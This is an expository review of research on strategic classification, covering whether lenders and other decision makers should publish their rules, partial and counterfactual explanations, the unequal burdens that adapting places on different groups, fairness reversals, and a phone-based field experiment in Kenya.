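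Adding noise to the feature avoids this problem. Suppose the test randomly records half of the true 1s as 2s, and the decision maker accepts everyone with a recorded 2. People with a true score of 1 again have a 50% chance of being accepted and no reason to fake, and accuracy is again 75%. The decision maker never sees the true scores, so it can't break its promise. A regulator could create such noise by limiting the information that lenders receive.

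In another of their examples, two groups are equally qualified but have different costs of changing their scores. The most accurate single cutoff makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whichever group has the higher costs. With enough noise, neither group has a reason to change its scores, and the rule is equally accurate for both.

Like the lottery for loans, these random rules work only if people respond before the draw. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that drawing the rule and revealing it first is better when the decision maker is still learning and may face the most difficult possible sequence of applicants. The mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule then become a shrinking share of all decisions, whereas they can remain a constant share if it hides the draw until people have responded. Revealing the rule gives the decision maker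 more control over how people respond and makes it harder for their responses to hide where they started.

### Why the results disagree

The models make very different assumptions about what people do when they can't see the rule. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) assumes that people are honest when the rule is secret. It defines the *price of transparency* as the decision maker's error under a published rule divided by its error under a secret one.

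Akyol and colleagues give the example of a professor who wants a student to look somewhat better than the student really is. A hiring committee knows how much professors tend to exaggerate, and uses their letters to sort candidates into groups. Suppose the exaggeration that professors want varies as much as the students' true quality and is unrelated to it. Their formula then gives a price of transparency of about 1.5 if the committee uses two groups and about 3.1 if it uses four. The price can never be below 1, because the comparison is always with honest letters.

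A secret cutoff of 600 has the same advantage if nobody responds to it. Ghalme and colleagues assume instead that people guess the rule, and Shao and colleagues assume that people rely on old rules. It may be fair to assume that nobody responds when people provided their data before they knew anyone would judge them by it, but this is a poor assumption for a credit score, because there is so much advice online about how to raise it.

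How publishing compares with secrecy also depends on whether the decision maker has prepared for people's responses, as in the example with cutoffs of 600 and 620. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports field evidence that disclosing the rule reduced predictive performance by about 23% for standard rules but only about 8% for a rule designed to withstand manipulation.

If people can really improve, the best policy may be different. In Braverman and Garg's example, suppose that paying 0.5 turns an unqualified person into a qualified one. Under a published rule that accepts only people with a 2, everyone with a 1 would then improve, and every decision would be right. The random rule would still be right only 75% of the time, because it removes the incentive to improve along with the incentive to fake.

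The models also differ in whose gains they include. Ghalme and colleagues count only errors, so by their measure a published cutoff of 620 is perfect in the lending example. But the hundred good borrowers who start below it spend a total of 52.5 units on extra points, and each loan is worth 1 unit. Braverman and Garg would subtract this spending from the benefit of accurate decisions. Wang and colleagues calculate the firm's and the applicants' gains separately, and find that they often conflict. They conclude that laws giving people a right to an explanation, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, may not make them better off. In their model, applicants who learn what counts may have to spend more on education for a job that pays the same.

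## Can partial disclosure do better than the full rule?

A decision maker can reveal only part of its rule. A lender might tell a rejected applicant what would have got them a loan, say that its cutoff is one of two numbers, or give a rough idea of the cutoff. Podimata notes that no model of partial information has become standard.

### Telling each person one way to qualify

A *counterfactual explanation* tells a rejected person about a change that would have led to acceptance, such as having 20% less credit card debt. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) studies a decision maker that can use at most k different explanations, each a set of features that guarantees acceptance. A rejected person receives one explanation and knows nothing about the rest of the policy or what other people were told. They make the change if acceptance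 is worth the effort to them, and otherwise keep their features. If a person would follow any of several explanations, the decision maker gives them the one with the highest chance of repayment.

The limit on the number of explanations protects trade secrets. Without it, an outsider could reconstruct the policy by submitting applications with invented features.

This kind of disclosure can earn a lender more than the best published policy. Take the earlier example in which the top, middle and bottom groups make up 10%, 80% and 10% of applicants, and are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 each to the lender if accepted. Moving up one step costs 0.6 and moving up two costs 1.2. The best published policy earns 0.822 per applicant. A lender that uses explanations can accept the top and bottom groups, reject the middle, and tell people in the middle only that the top group's features would get them a loan.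 They all move up, and the lender earns

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

If the lender published this policy, people in the middle would see that applicants with worse features get loans. They would move down, which takes no effort, and the lender would earn only 0.36. The lender does better with partial disclosure because the middle group doesn't know that moving down would get them a loan.

### Choosing the explanations

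Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, even for a fixed policy. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove this using *set cover*, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a collection together contain every element. They turn each element into a group of rejected applicants, and each set into accepted features that only the groups for its elements can reach. The lender can then get everyone to move with k explanations only if k of the sets cover all the elements.

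A simple method still has a guarantee because explanations have diminishing returns. Suppose there are six equally large groups of rejected applicants and three equally profitable accepted profiles.

| Profile in the explanation | Groups willing to move there |
|---|---|
| Low debt | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Long employment | 1, 2, 3 |
| High savings | 4, 5, 6 |

By itself, the long-employment profile gets three groups to move. If the lender already uses the low-debt profile, adding long employment gains only group 1. A function f with this property is *submodular*. For any list of explanations S, any longer list T that contains it, and any explanation x that is on neither,

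f(S with x added) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x added) − f(T).

A *greedy* algorithm repeatedly adds the explanation that brings the largest immediate gain until it has k. With two explanations, it picks low debt first and then either of the others, which gets five groups to move. Long employment and high savings together would have got all six to move.

The greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the highest possible utility. At any stage, adding all k explanations from the best list would close the remaining gap to that maximum. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. The argument requires that an extra explanation never lowers utility, which holds when the policy is fixed and sensible.

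The decision maker can also choose the policy and the explanations together. For any given list, the best policy is easy to find and needs no randomness. It accepts everyone whose features are on the list and rejects everyone who is unprofitable. It also rejects profitable people who would move to better features on the list, and accepts the rest.

An extra explanation can now lower utility, because the decision maker has to accept everyone who already has the features it recommends. In the three-group example, if the lender also recommends the middle group's features, that group gets loans without changing its features, and utility falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore use a randomised version of the greedy algorithm, which picks at random among the k most valuable additions at each step. This version has a weaker guarantee of about 37% of the best possible utility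 on average.

### Results on loan and credit card data

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both algorithms on 1,266,817 loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform, and on the same records of 30,000 credit card holders that Tsirtsis and colleagues used. They allowed 20 explanations for the loan data, which had 400 possible sets of features, and 160 for the credit card data, which had 3,200. As in the earlier test, they set γ so that a lender that ignored responses would accept half the applicants. For the loans, γ was 0.97.

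Both algorithms earned more than a policy without explanations. They also earned more than explanations chosen to make the changes easiest for people, or to offer as many people as possible a change they would make. Choosing the policy and explanations together helped most when features were easy to change, and it made a particularly large difference in the credit card data, where some features are fixed. Choosing only the explanations left most people who responded no more likely to repay, but choosing the policy as well led a large share to improve. The responses were simulated, and the link between features and repayment stayed fixed.

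The lender keeps some of its advantage even if people talk to each other. In another test on the loan data, some applicants also learned about a second explanation, picked at random from the list, and followed whichever was better for them. The jointly chosen policy and explanations kept a clear advantage even when applicants often learned about a second explanation.

A list chosen only for profit can leave out whole groups. With 32 explanations for the credit card holders, the greedy algorithm concentrated on people aged 25 to 59 and provided none for people over 60. Since nobody can change their age group, an explanation based on a younger person's features is useless to someone over 60. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez then limited how many explanations each age group could have, which made the improvement more even across age groups. Under such a limit, the greedy algorithm's guarantee falls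 from 63% to 50%.

### True statements that leave something out

Instead of advising people individually, a decision maker can give everyone the same true but partial information about the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, people start with the same beliefs about which rule is in use. The decision maker publishes a list of possible rules that must include the real one. People then eliminate the rules that aren't on the list, rescale the remaining probabilities, and choose their best response.

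In one of the paper's examples, converted to credit scores, an unqualified applicant has a score of 590 and a qualified one has 598. The true standard is 596, the lender's cutoff is 600, and raising a score by one point again costs 0.05. Both applicants initially assign a 20% probability to a cutoff of 592, 10% to 600 and 70% to 604.

| What the lender says | Unqualified applicant (590) | Qualified applicant (598) |
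|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 600 | Moves to 600, accepted | Moves to 600, accepted |
| Nothing | Moves to 604, accepted | Moves to 604, accepted |
| The cutoff is 592 or 600 | Moves to 592, rejected | Moves to 600, accepted |

After the last statement, both applicants believe that the cutoff is 592 with probability two thirds. The applicant at 590 moves to 592, which costs 0.10 and is worth 0.57 after costs, because moving to 600 is worth only 0.50 after costs. The applicant at 598 needs only two more points to be certain of a loan, so they move to 600. The statement helps the qualified applicant, who starts at 598, because they can guarantee a loan at a lower cost than the applicant at 590 can.

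A lender that could choose any cutoff could also get both decisions right by publishing 611. An applicant at 590 couldn't reach that score, but the qualified applicant would have to gain 13 points instead of two. If the real cutoff is already at the top of the scale, the lender can't raise it, and partial disclosure can be more accurate than any published cutoff. In another of the paper's examples, partial disclosure raises accuracy from 55% to 100%.

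These results require that the lender know what people believe and that people take the statement at face value. An applicant who wondered why the lender had mentioned 592 might guess that the real cutoff was 600. For arbitrary beliefs, finding the best list is NP-hard even with a single score, although there is a fast algorithm if people consider a finite number of cutoffs equally likely. Complicated rules can also make it too hard for applicants to work out their best response.

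The best disclosure also depends on which errors matter most. If the cutoff is fixed at or above the true standard, full publication always minimises wrongful rejections. Saying nothing causes no more wrongful acceptances than full publication, but a partial statement can cause fewer than either, as in the table.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that people are more cautious and change their features only if every rule on the list would then accept them. For example, a firm might announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for the other to be sure of passing, and some will decide that this takes too much effort.

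In a simulation with two features, a linear rule was 88.4% accurate when the decision maker disclosed it fully. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when the decision maker disclosed only a list of two possible rules, and to 99.2% with three. The features that satisfy all three rules can form a region with corners, which separated the two groups better than a single straight line. Hiding only the cutoff doesn't have this effect, because the possible dividing lines are then all parallel.

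In a second simulation, the average cost for qualified people to guarantee acceptance fell at first as the list grew, because the decision maker could choose a better rule. It then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that a regulator could consider this effect when limiting the amount of ambiguity.

### Vague explanations and faking

A bank may worry that precise explanations help people fake their applications. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) simulates 100 people who each have a real feature, such as income, and a declared one. The bank sees only the declared feature, but repayment depends on the real one. Rejected people receive a precise or vague estimate of the cutoff. They can then improve the real feature, fake the declared one, or do some of each.

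When estimates were precise, people just below the cutoff faked as much as they needed to, and the bank wrongly accepted more of them. Vague estimates reduced these wrongful acceptances because some people faked too little to be accepted, while others overestimated how much they needed and gave up. But people who were willing to improve would have faced the same uncertainty.

Detection reduced the problem without making explanations vaguer. In the model, the probability of getting caught is f^(1/φ), where f is the amount of faking and φ is how effective detection is. For example, an applicant might be 0.2 below the cutoff, with acceptance worth 1, improving costing 3 per unit, and faking costing 1.5 per unit. An applicant caught faking loses the loan and incurs a penalty of 4.5.

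| Detection effectiveness φ | Chance of getting caught | Net benefit of faking | Net benefit of improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.8% | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Better detection makes improving a better choice than faking here, even though it takes twice as much effort. In the simulations, precise explanations no longer increased wrongful acceptances once detection was effective. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of a whole population, where combining explanations with detection can lead everyone who adapts to do so by improving.

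Barsotti and colleagues also let some people partly copy the average response of others, which again reduced wrongful acceptances. People near the cutoff copied people too far from it to try, so they faked less and fell short. People far from the cutoff faked slightly more, but not enough to get a loan. The bank never adjusted its cutoff in these simulations.

### What the law requires

The law requires some decision makers to explain their decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that rejects an application to give its specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score. But the official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. Applicants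 therefore learn which features hurt them, but not necessarily what change would be enough for approval.

The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in an understandable way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, and the company doesn't necessarily have to disclose its algorithm. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs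 both sides' interests.

The court also said that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A statement that the cutoff is 592 or 600 probably wouldn't meet the standard, because it presents the real cutoff together with one the lender never used.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it. It covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, hiring and school admissions, and applies even if a person makes the final decision. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

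### Whose interests do explanations serve?

None of these laws requires a lender to recommend the easiest way to qualify, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's algorithms often don't. In one example from the credit card data, a student has a 16% risk of default. The easiest explanation to follow is to cut the monthly bill by about $150 and the number of high-spending months from four in six to two, which lowers the risk to 13%. The student would be willing to follow either this explanation or a more demanding one, but the algorithm gives only the more demanding one, which is to cut the bill by about $400 and have only one high-spending month, lowering the risk to 11%.

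Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez reply that the larger improvement is likely to leave the student better off in the long run. That is plausible for someone who would otherwise build up debt, but it depends on the changes causing the lower risk of default. Even then, a lower risk may not make the student better off overall, since they may have had a good reason to spend the extra $250.

Explanations can harm people more directly if they mislead them about what a change will achieve. Suppose customers infer from an insurer's simplified explanation that every safety device lowers the premium by €100, when only the first does. A customer who buys three for €60 each expects to gain €120 but loses €80. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, simulated 100 people who responded to simplified approximations of a rule. With LIME, a popular explanation method, 95%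 ended up worse off than if they had done nothing. With Taylor expansions, another method, 49% did.

Explanations that recommend a specific change and correctly state its result avoid this problem, because people can compare the benefit with their own costs. Vo and colleagues prove that if other explanations can produce a set of responses without harming anyone, such recommendations can produce it too, so a decision maker that wants to avoid harm doesn't need vaguer explanations. To choose the right recommendations, the decision maker must know enough about people to predict how they will respond.

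This guarantee only compares following the recommendation with doing nothing, and the decision maker controls what happens to people who do nothing. In the three-group example, people in the middle gain 0.40 by moving up, so the explanation doesn't harm them by this definition. But 70% of them would repay without changing anything, and the lender breaks even if 10% repay. The lender rejects them because they would give up 0.60 to become better borrowers, while it accepts people at the bottom, who are less likely to repay.

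*Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) extends the model to any number of recommendations per person, which makes it more likely that one of them suits that person. The student could then see both options and decide whether the lower risk was worth the extra $250. The lender would gain less whenever people chose the easier option.

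## Who bears the cost of adapting to a published rule?

When a lender raises its cutoff from 600 to 620 to guard against gaming, good borrowers who start in between have to raise their scores to qualify. This is harder for some people than for others. In the models that Podimata surveys, people can differ in the features they start with, in how much money or effort it takes them to change those features, and in how well they understand the rule. Any of these differences can make the same rule harder on one group than on another.

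### What qualified people have to pay

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the cost to people who deserve a positive decision:

social burden = the average, over all qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to get accepted.

The average includes people who would rather give up than adapt to the rule, so it doesn't depend on everyone responding as the model predicts. The average leaves out unqualified people, partly because a loan they can't repay may harm them.

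Milli and colleagues assume that every response is gaming and that features with better outcomes are harder to reach. They prove that a decision maker who uses the cutoff that would be most accurate without gaming can become more accurate only by increasing the social burden. Under these assumptions, any rule works like a cutoff on the chance of a good outcome, much as in Hardt and colleagues' model. Lowering the cutoff lets in more unqualified people, so the decision maker has to raise it to improve accuracy, and qualified people must then change their features more to be accepted. The most accurate rule therefore imposes a higher burden than any rule with a lower cutoff.

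A decision maker can also choose a rule between the strictest and the most lenient. Milli and colleagues recommend this in their example of an organisation that distributes aid after a disaster. A strict rule would hurt the qualified people, who are those in need, because they may find it very hard to change their features. But a lenient rule would let other people use up the aid.

### When the same points cost some people more

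Suppose applicants with savings pay 0.05 per point, as before, while applicants without savings pay 0.10. The first group can add up to 20 points and the second up to 10. Each group has five applicants at each score from 580 to 619, and only those who start at 600 or above would repay a loan, whatever they do to their scores. The lender must use the same cutoff for both groups.

| Cutoff | Burden, with savings | Burden, without savings | Bad borrowers accepted, with savings | Bad borrowers accepted, without savings | Good borrowers rejected, without savings |
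|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 610 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 615 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 620 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The burden on good borrowers without savings is always twice as large. At a cutoff of 620, it averages more than a loan is worth to them, and half of them give up. Milli and colleagues call the difference between the two burdens the *social gap*. If one group's costs are κ times the other's, and qualified people in both groups start with the same features, then

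social gap = (κ − 1) × burden on the group with lower costs.

The gap therefore grows whenever the burden does. It can also grow when both groups face equal costs, if qualified people in one group tend to start with worse features. For example, an employer might treat grammatical mistakes in an application as a sign of carelessness. Qualified candidates who aren't native speakers will make more of these mistakes, so they have further to go to meet a stricter standard.

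Milli and colleagues looked for this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, lenders typically require a score of 58 for loans at their prime rate. Borrowers counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so they generally have to raise their scores further to reach a cutoff, even if each point costs everyone the same. The social gap widened as the cutoff rose, at every cost per point they tried. It widened faster when they assumed that points cost Black borrowers more. The scores and defaults were real, but the costs were assumed, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

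The result also depends on measuring burden instead of people's net benefit. With a cutoff of 640, nobody in the lending example would get a loan, so both groups would have a net benefit of zero, but the gap in burden would be larger than at lower cutoffs.

### Mistakes that favour the same group

The table also illustrates a result from *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018). A cutoff of 610 perfectly separates good borrowers from bad among applicants without savings, and a cutoff of 620 does so among applicants with savings. Any cutoff below 610 accepts more bad borrowers without accepting any more good ones, and any cutoff above 620 rejects more good borrowers without rejecting any more bad ones. The best cutoff is therefore between 610 and 620, however the lender weighs the two kinds of mistake. In that range, all the bad borrowers the lender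 accepts have savings, and all the good borrowers it rejects have none.

Hu and colleagues prove this for a single feature with a wide range of cost functions, and for several features if changing each one takes a fixed amount of effort per unit. The mistakes come from using one rule for groups with different costs. The lender in their model knows both groups' costs exactly but can't apply separate cutoffs, which the law often forbids.

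In the table, every cutoff from 610 to 620 produces 50 mistakes, so a lender that only counts mistakes has no reason to prefer one over another. If each extra point costs more than the last, and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the cutoff with the fewest mistakes sorts the advantaged group perfectly, and all the remaining mistakes are wrongful rejections in the other group. If each extra point costs less than the last, the best cutoff sorts the disadvantaged group perfectly, and the remaining mistakes are wrongful approvals in the advantaged group. These results assume that both groups are the same size and have evenly spread scores.

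*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) instead minimises the error rate of the worst-off group. By that standard, the best cutoff would be 615, with 25 mistakes in each group. But those mistakes give loans to applicants with savings and deny loans to applicants without savings.

### A subsidy that leaves applicants worse off

If unequal costs cause these mistakes, the lender could pay part of the costs of applicants without savings. Suppose the lender would rather make a bad loan than reject a good borrower, so it starts with a cutoff of 610. If it then pays half the cost of each point for applicants without savings, both groups pay 0.05 per point, and the lender can sort everyone perfectly by raising the cutoff to 620.

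| Starting score of a good borrower without savings | Cost to reach 610, without the subsidy | Cost to reach 620, with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 605 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 610 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 615 | 0 | 0.25 |

None of these borrowers gains from the subsidy, and everyone who starts above 600 loses, because each point costs half as much but they need up to ten more points. Good borrowers with savings also have to pay to reach the higher cutoff, and the fifty bad borrowers with savings no longer get loans. The lender spends 52.5 units on the subsidy and avoids fifty bad loans. If avoiding a bad loan is worth 2 units, the lender's net gain is 47.5 units.

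Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy can have this effect even when the lender chooses the size of the subsidy and the cutoff in its own interest. In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1, and people in the disadvantaged group are qualified if they score at least 0.3. The lender pays about 44% of their costs and raises its cutoff from about 0.40 to 0.55. Qualified people in that group with scores from 0.30 to about 0.35, whom the lender used to accept, can no longer reach the cutoff, and nobody in either group is better off. Hu and colleagues also construct a case in which the lender and both groups would all prefer that nobody could change their features.

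These outcomes are possible, but many subsidies do help the people who receive them. Hu and colleagues suggest that a decision maker can avoid the harm by keeping its rule unchanged when it introduces the subsidy. In the lending example, good borrowers without savings would then pay half as much to reach 610. But fifty bad borrowers without savings could also reach it, so the lender would be paying for its own mistakes. Jin and colleagues' subsidies for real improvement avoid this problem because applicants must be no worse off for taking part.

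### Learning the rule from friends

People can also differ in what they know. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021), the decision maker keeps its rule secret, and people estimate it from the features and scores of others in their group. They can learn only about features that vary within the group. If everyone in a student's group has similar marks, the student can't learn from their scores how much marks count. People in this model are cautious, so they assume that any feature they have no information about doesn't matter.

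The decision maker in this model knows what determines quality, every change is real, and the chosen weights produce the largest total improvement across two groups. Even so, one group can get worse. One of the paper's numerical examples can be illustrated with a university that scores students on their marks and their activities outside class, although only marks matter for quality. The first group gets better marks by giving up activities, which frees time for study. The second group learns a lot from its activities, so giving them up lowers its marks.

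The first group has the most to gain, so the university penalises activities. The second group has learned how the university treats activities but not how it treats marks, so its students give up activities, and their marks fall. The table gives the change in quality calculated from the paper's numbers, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

| Rule | What people know | First group | Second group |
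|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total improvement | What they learn from peers | +2.11 | −0.16 |
| Largest total improvement | The full rule | +2.21 | −0.06 |
| True weights (marks only) | What they learn from peers | +1.50 | 0 |
| True weights (marks only) | The full rule | +1.00 | +0.25 |

Telling everyone the full rule reduces the harm to the second group but doesn't remove it, because the two groups still respond differently to the same incentive. Bechavod and colleagues prove that unequal information alone can't lower a group's quality. If one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's for every possible change, neither group gets worse under the rule with the largest total improvement. If everyone knows the full rule, a rule with the true weights harms no group. This gives a bank mainly interested in accurate predictions a reason to publish its rule, although the total improvement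 may be smaller.

Unequal information can still make one group improve more than the other. Bechavod and colleagues simulated responses using Taiwanese credit card data and data on Americans' incomes. When they gave everyone the same costs, both groups improved in every comparison, but often by different amounts. In the credit card data, the gap in improvement was 0.34 between people aged 25 or under and older people, and 0.05 between people with more and less education. When the researchers gave the groups different random costs, one of the two age groups got worse.

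Ahmadi and colleagues' target levels create a similar conflict when everyone knows the targets, because the target that produces the most total improvement may be too high for the people who start lowest to reach.

### When a fairness requirement backfires

A decision maker can build fairness into its rule, for example by reducing the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) found in *Unfairness Despite Awareness* that such a rule can become less fair than an ordinary one once people respond to it, even if both groups have the same costs and information.

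Suppose a lender with a cutoff of 600 would accept 50% of an advantaged group and 30% of a disadvantaged group if nobody responded to the rule. Many people in the advantaged group have scores just above 600, so the lender raises its cutoff to 610 to narrow the gap. Everyone can game their score by up to 20 points.

| Cutoff | Acceptance rates if nobody responds (advantaged, disadvantaged) | Gap | Acceptance rates after people respond | Gap |
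|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50%, 30% | 20 points | 90%, 75% | 15 points |
| 610 | 30%, 20% | 10 points | 80%, 40% | 40 points |

If nobody responds, the higher cutoff excludes people with scores from 600 to 609, who make up 20% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group. But those people can easily reach 610, so once everyone responds, the higher cutoff instead excludes people who started between 580 and 589, who make up 10% of the advantaged group and 35% of the disadvantaged group.

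Estornell and colleagues prove that for cutoffs on a single feature, under mild conditions on the data, this reversal occurs at some level of gaming exactly when the fair rule has a higher cutoff than the ordinary one. A lender that makes its rule fairer by lowering the cutoff therefore avoids it. The result also holds if fairness means equal acceptance rates among qualified people, or among unqualified people. The stricter rule can at the same time become more accurate than the ordinary one, because it guards better against gaming, so a lender that checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

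They tested the idea on data about reoffending, law students' bar exam results and crime rates in American communities, again with simulated responses. With a single feature, the fair cutoff was higher than the ordinary one in all but one of their examples. With several features, reversals were common in the law school and crime data but infrequent in the reoffending data.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed cutoffs also violate fairness between individuals when people respond to them. They give conditions under which a random rule achieves this fairness, and use linear programming to find the best such rule.

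### Fairness when people can improve

If people can become better qualified, a fairness requirement also affects how many of them try. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh study a firm that equalises acceptance rates between two groups, either for everyone or only for qualified people. They find that a firm that ignores how people will respond can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, even if both groups now have the same opportunities and differ only because of past disadvantages.

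A lower cutoff is one way this can happen. In the earlier example, people game the rule if they are less than 6 points below the cutoff and improve if they are between 6 and 25 points below it. Suppose a disadvantaged group has five unqualified applicants at each score from 580 to 599, a hundred in all.

| Cutoff | Do nothing | Game | Improve | Get loans, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 590 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 96 |
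| 600 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 87 |
| 605 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

Lowering the cutoff from 600 to 590 gets nine more people a loan, but fifty fewer become good borrowers. A firm that anticipates this can keep the cutoff high enough to encourage improvement and adjust the other group's cutoff to equalise acceptance rates. In simulations based on American credit scores, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that such a firm could meet the same fairness requirements while preserving or strengthening the incentive to improve. However, the firm in their model sets a separate cutoff for each group, which Estornell and colleagues avoid in their own model because using group membership in decisions is often illegal.

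Giving extra weight to successful improvement, as Xie and colleagues propose, can also make decisions fairer. In one of their simulations, 40% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the advantaged group were qualified at the start. Studying succeeded a quarter of the time, and the decision maker caught a quarter of the cheats. An extra weight of 25% made the decisions fairer, with only a slight loss of utility.

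Rules that treat every response as gaming can also be unfair to people who have improved. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) points out that such a rule may reject them and so discourage others from making the effort. It proposes measuring how well decisions match people's true improvement, as well as comparing groups.

### Who decides what counts as improvement?

All of these models assume that the decision maker knows what quality is and that improvement means having more of it. This assumption is reasonable for a loan, because the borrower usually wants to repay it and the lender loses money if the borrower defaults. It is harder to defend when an agency scores people on merit or on how well they look after their children.

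The political scientist Virginia Eubanks discusses a case of this kind in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and the score draws on records of families' use of public services. Eubanks worries that parents will avoid services they need so that they don't look like a risk. If a mother stops going to counselling, her family may look safer in the county's records while her children become worse off. In a model that assumes a fixed link between features and outcomes, this would count as an improvement.

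Hu and colleagues also worry about rules that reward "a particular conception of merit" and then justify excluding everyone who falls short of it. They think the problem may be worse when people really improve. Suppose that extra points in the lending example made people better borrowers. Applicants with savings would improve enough to reach the cutoff of 610 from scores as low as 590, but applicants without savings would do so only from 600 or above. The two groups started out the same, but the lender's new records would show a real difference in repayment, which the lender could use to justify treating them differently.

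The people being judged often know things that the decision maker's data leave out, such as why a parent went to counselling, even if the decision maker is right that somebody has to set a standard and that it has the best data on outcomes. Publishing the rule lets people challenge its definition of improvement, though it doesn't settle who should define it. If parents can see that counselling raises their risk score, they can argue that seeking help is a sign of good care, and researchers can check whether they are right. If the rule is secret, parents can't make that argument, and they may avoid services that the score doesn't use. Challenging a published rule still takes time and expertise, which the people who find it hardest to adapt may not have.

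## Do people respond as the models assume?

Eubanks worries that parents will avoid counselling but does not show that they do, and nearly all the experiments described so far simulated people's responses. A few studies have measured what real people do when money, health insurance or a diploma depends on a rule.

### Paying people by how they use their phones

The closest test of the theory took place in Nairobi. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded their phone use. The app imitated those that offer small loans in Kenya based on phone records. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and lenders already had trouble with people gaming their rules. One fraudster spent months working out a lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

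Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what their phone use suggested about their income, intelligence or another trait. The experiment had three parts:

1. In some weeks, people received a flat payment however they used their phones. This gave a record of their usual behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The amounts varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. A shilling was worth about one US cent.
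3. In the last part, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if they used their phones like a high earner, for example. Some people knew only which trait the app was trying to detect. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how calls and texts would affect their payment.

Two kinds of rule set the payments in the last part. The standard rule was a regression that fitted people's usual behaviour. The robust rule was the one that should fit best after people responded, given the costs estimated in the second part. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the cost of a change rises with the square of its size, which gives

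new behaviour = usual behaviour + reward per unit ÷ cost.

They estimate that a reward of one cent per text gets people to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call gets them to make only about two more calls. The robust rule therefore relied less on texts. To detect high earners, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents per text and added 0.625 cents per call. The robust rule deducted 0.107 cents per text, with a further small deduction for evening texts, and added 0.542 cents per call.

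The table shows the typical error across all traits combined. The error is the gap, in dollars, between what people received and what they should have received given their actual trait.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing the hidden standard rule with a published robust one raised it by only 9.3%, slightly more than the 8% in the earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. When both rules were public, the robust one had an 11% lower error, which is unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

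The model was much better at choosing a rule than at predicting how much damage gaming would do. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the published robust rule, close to the actual $4.13, but it predicted $7.78 for the published standard rule, when the actual error was $4.64. A decision maker who relied on the second prediction would have expected publication to more than double the error, and so might have kept the rule secret.

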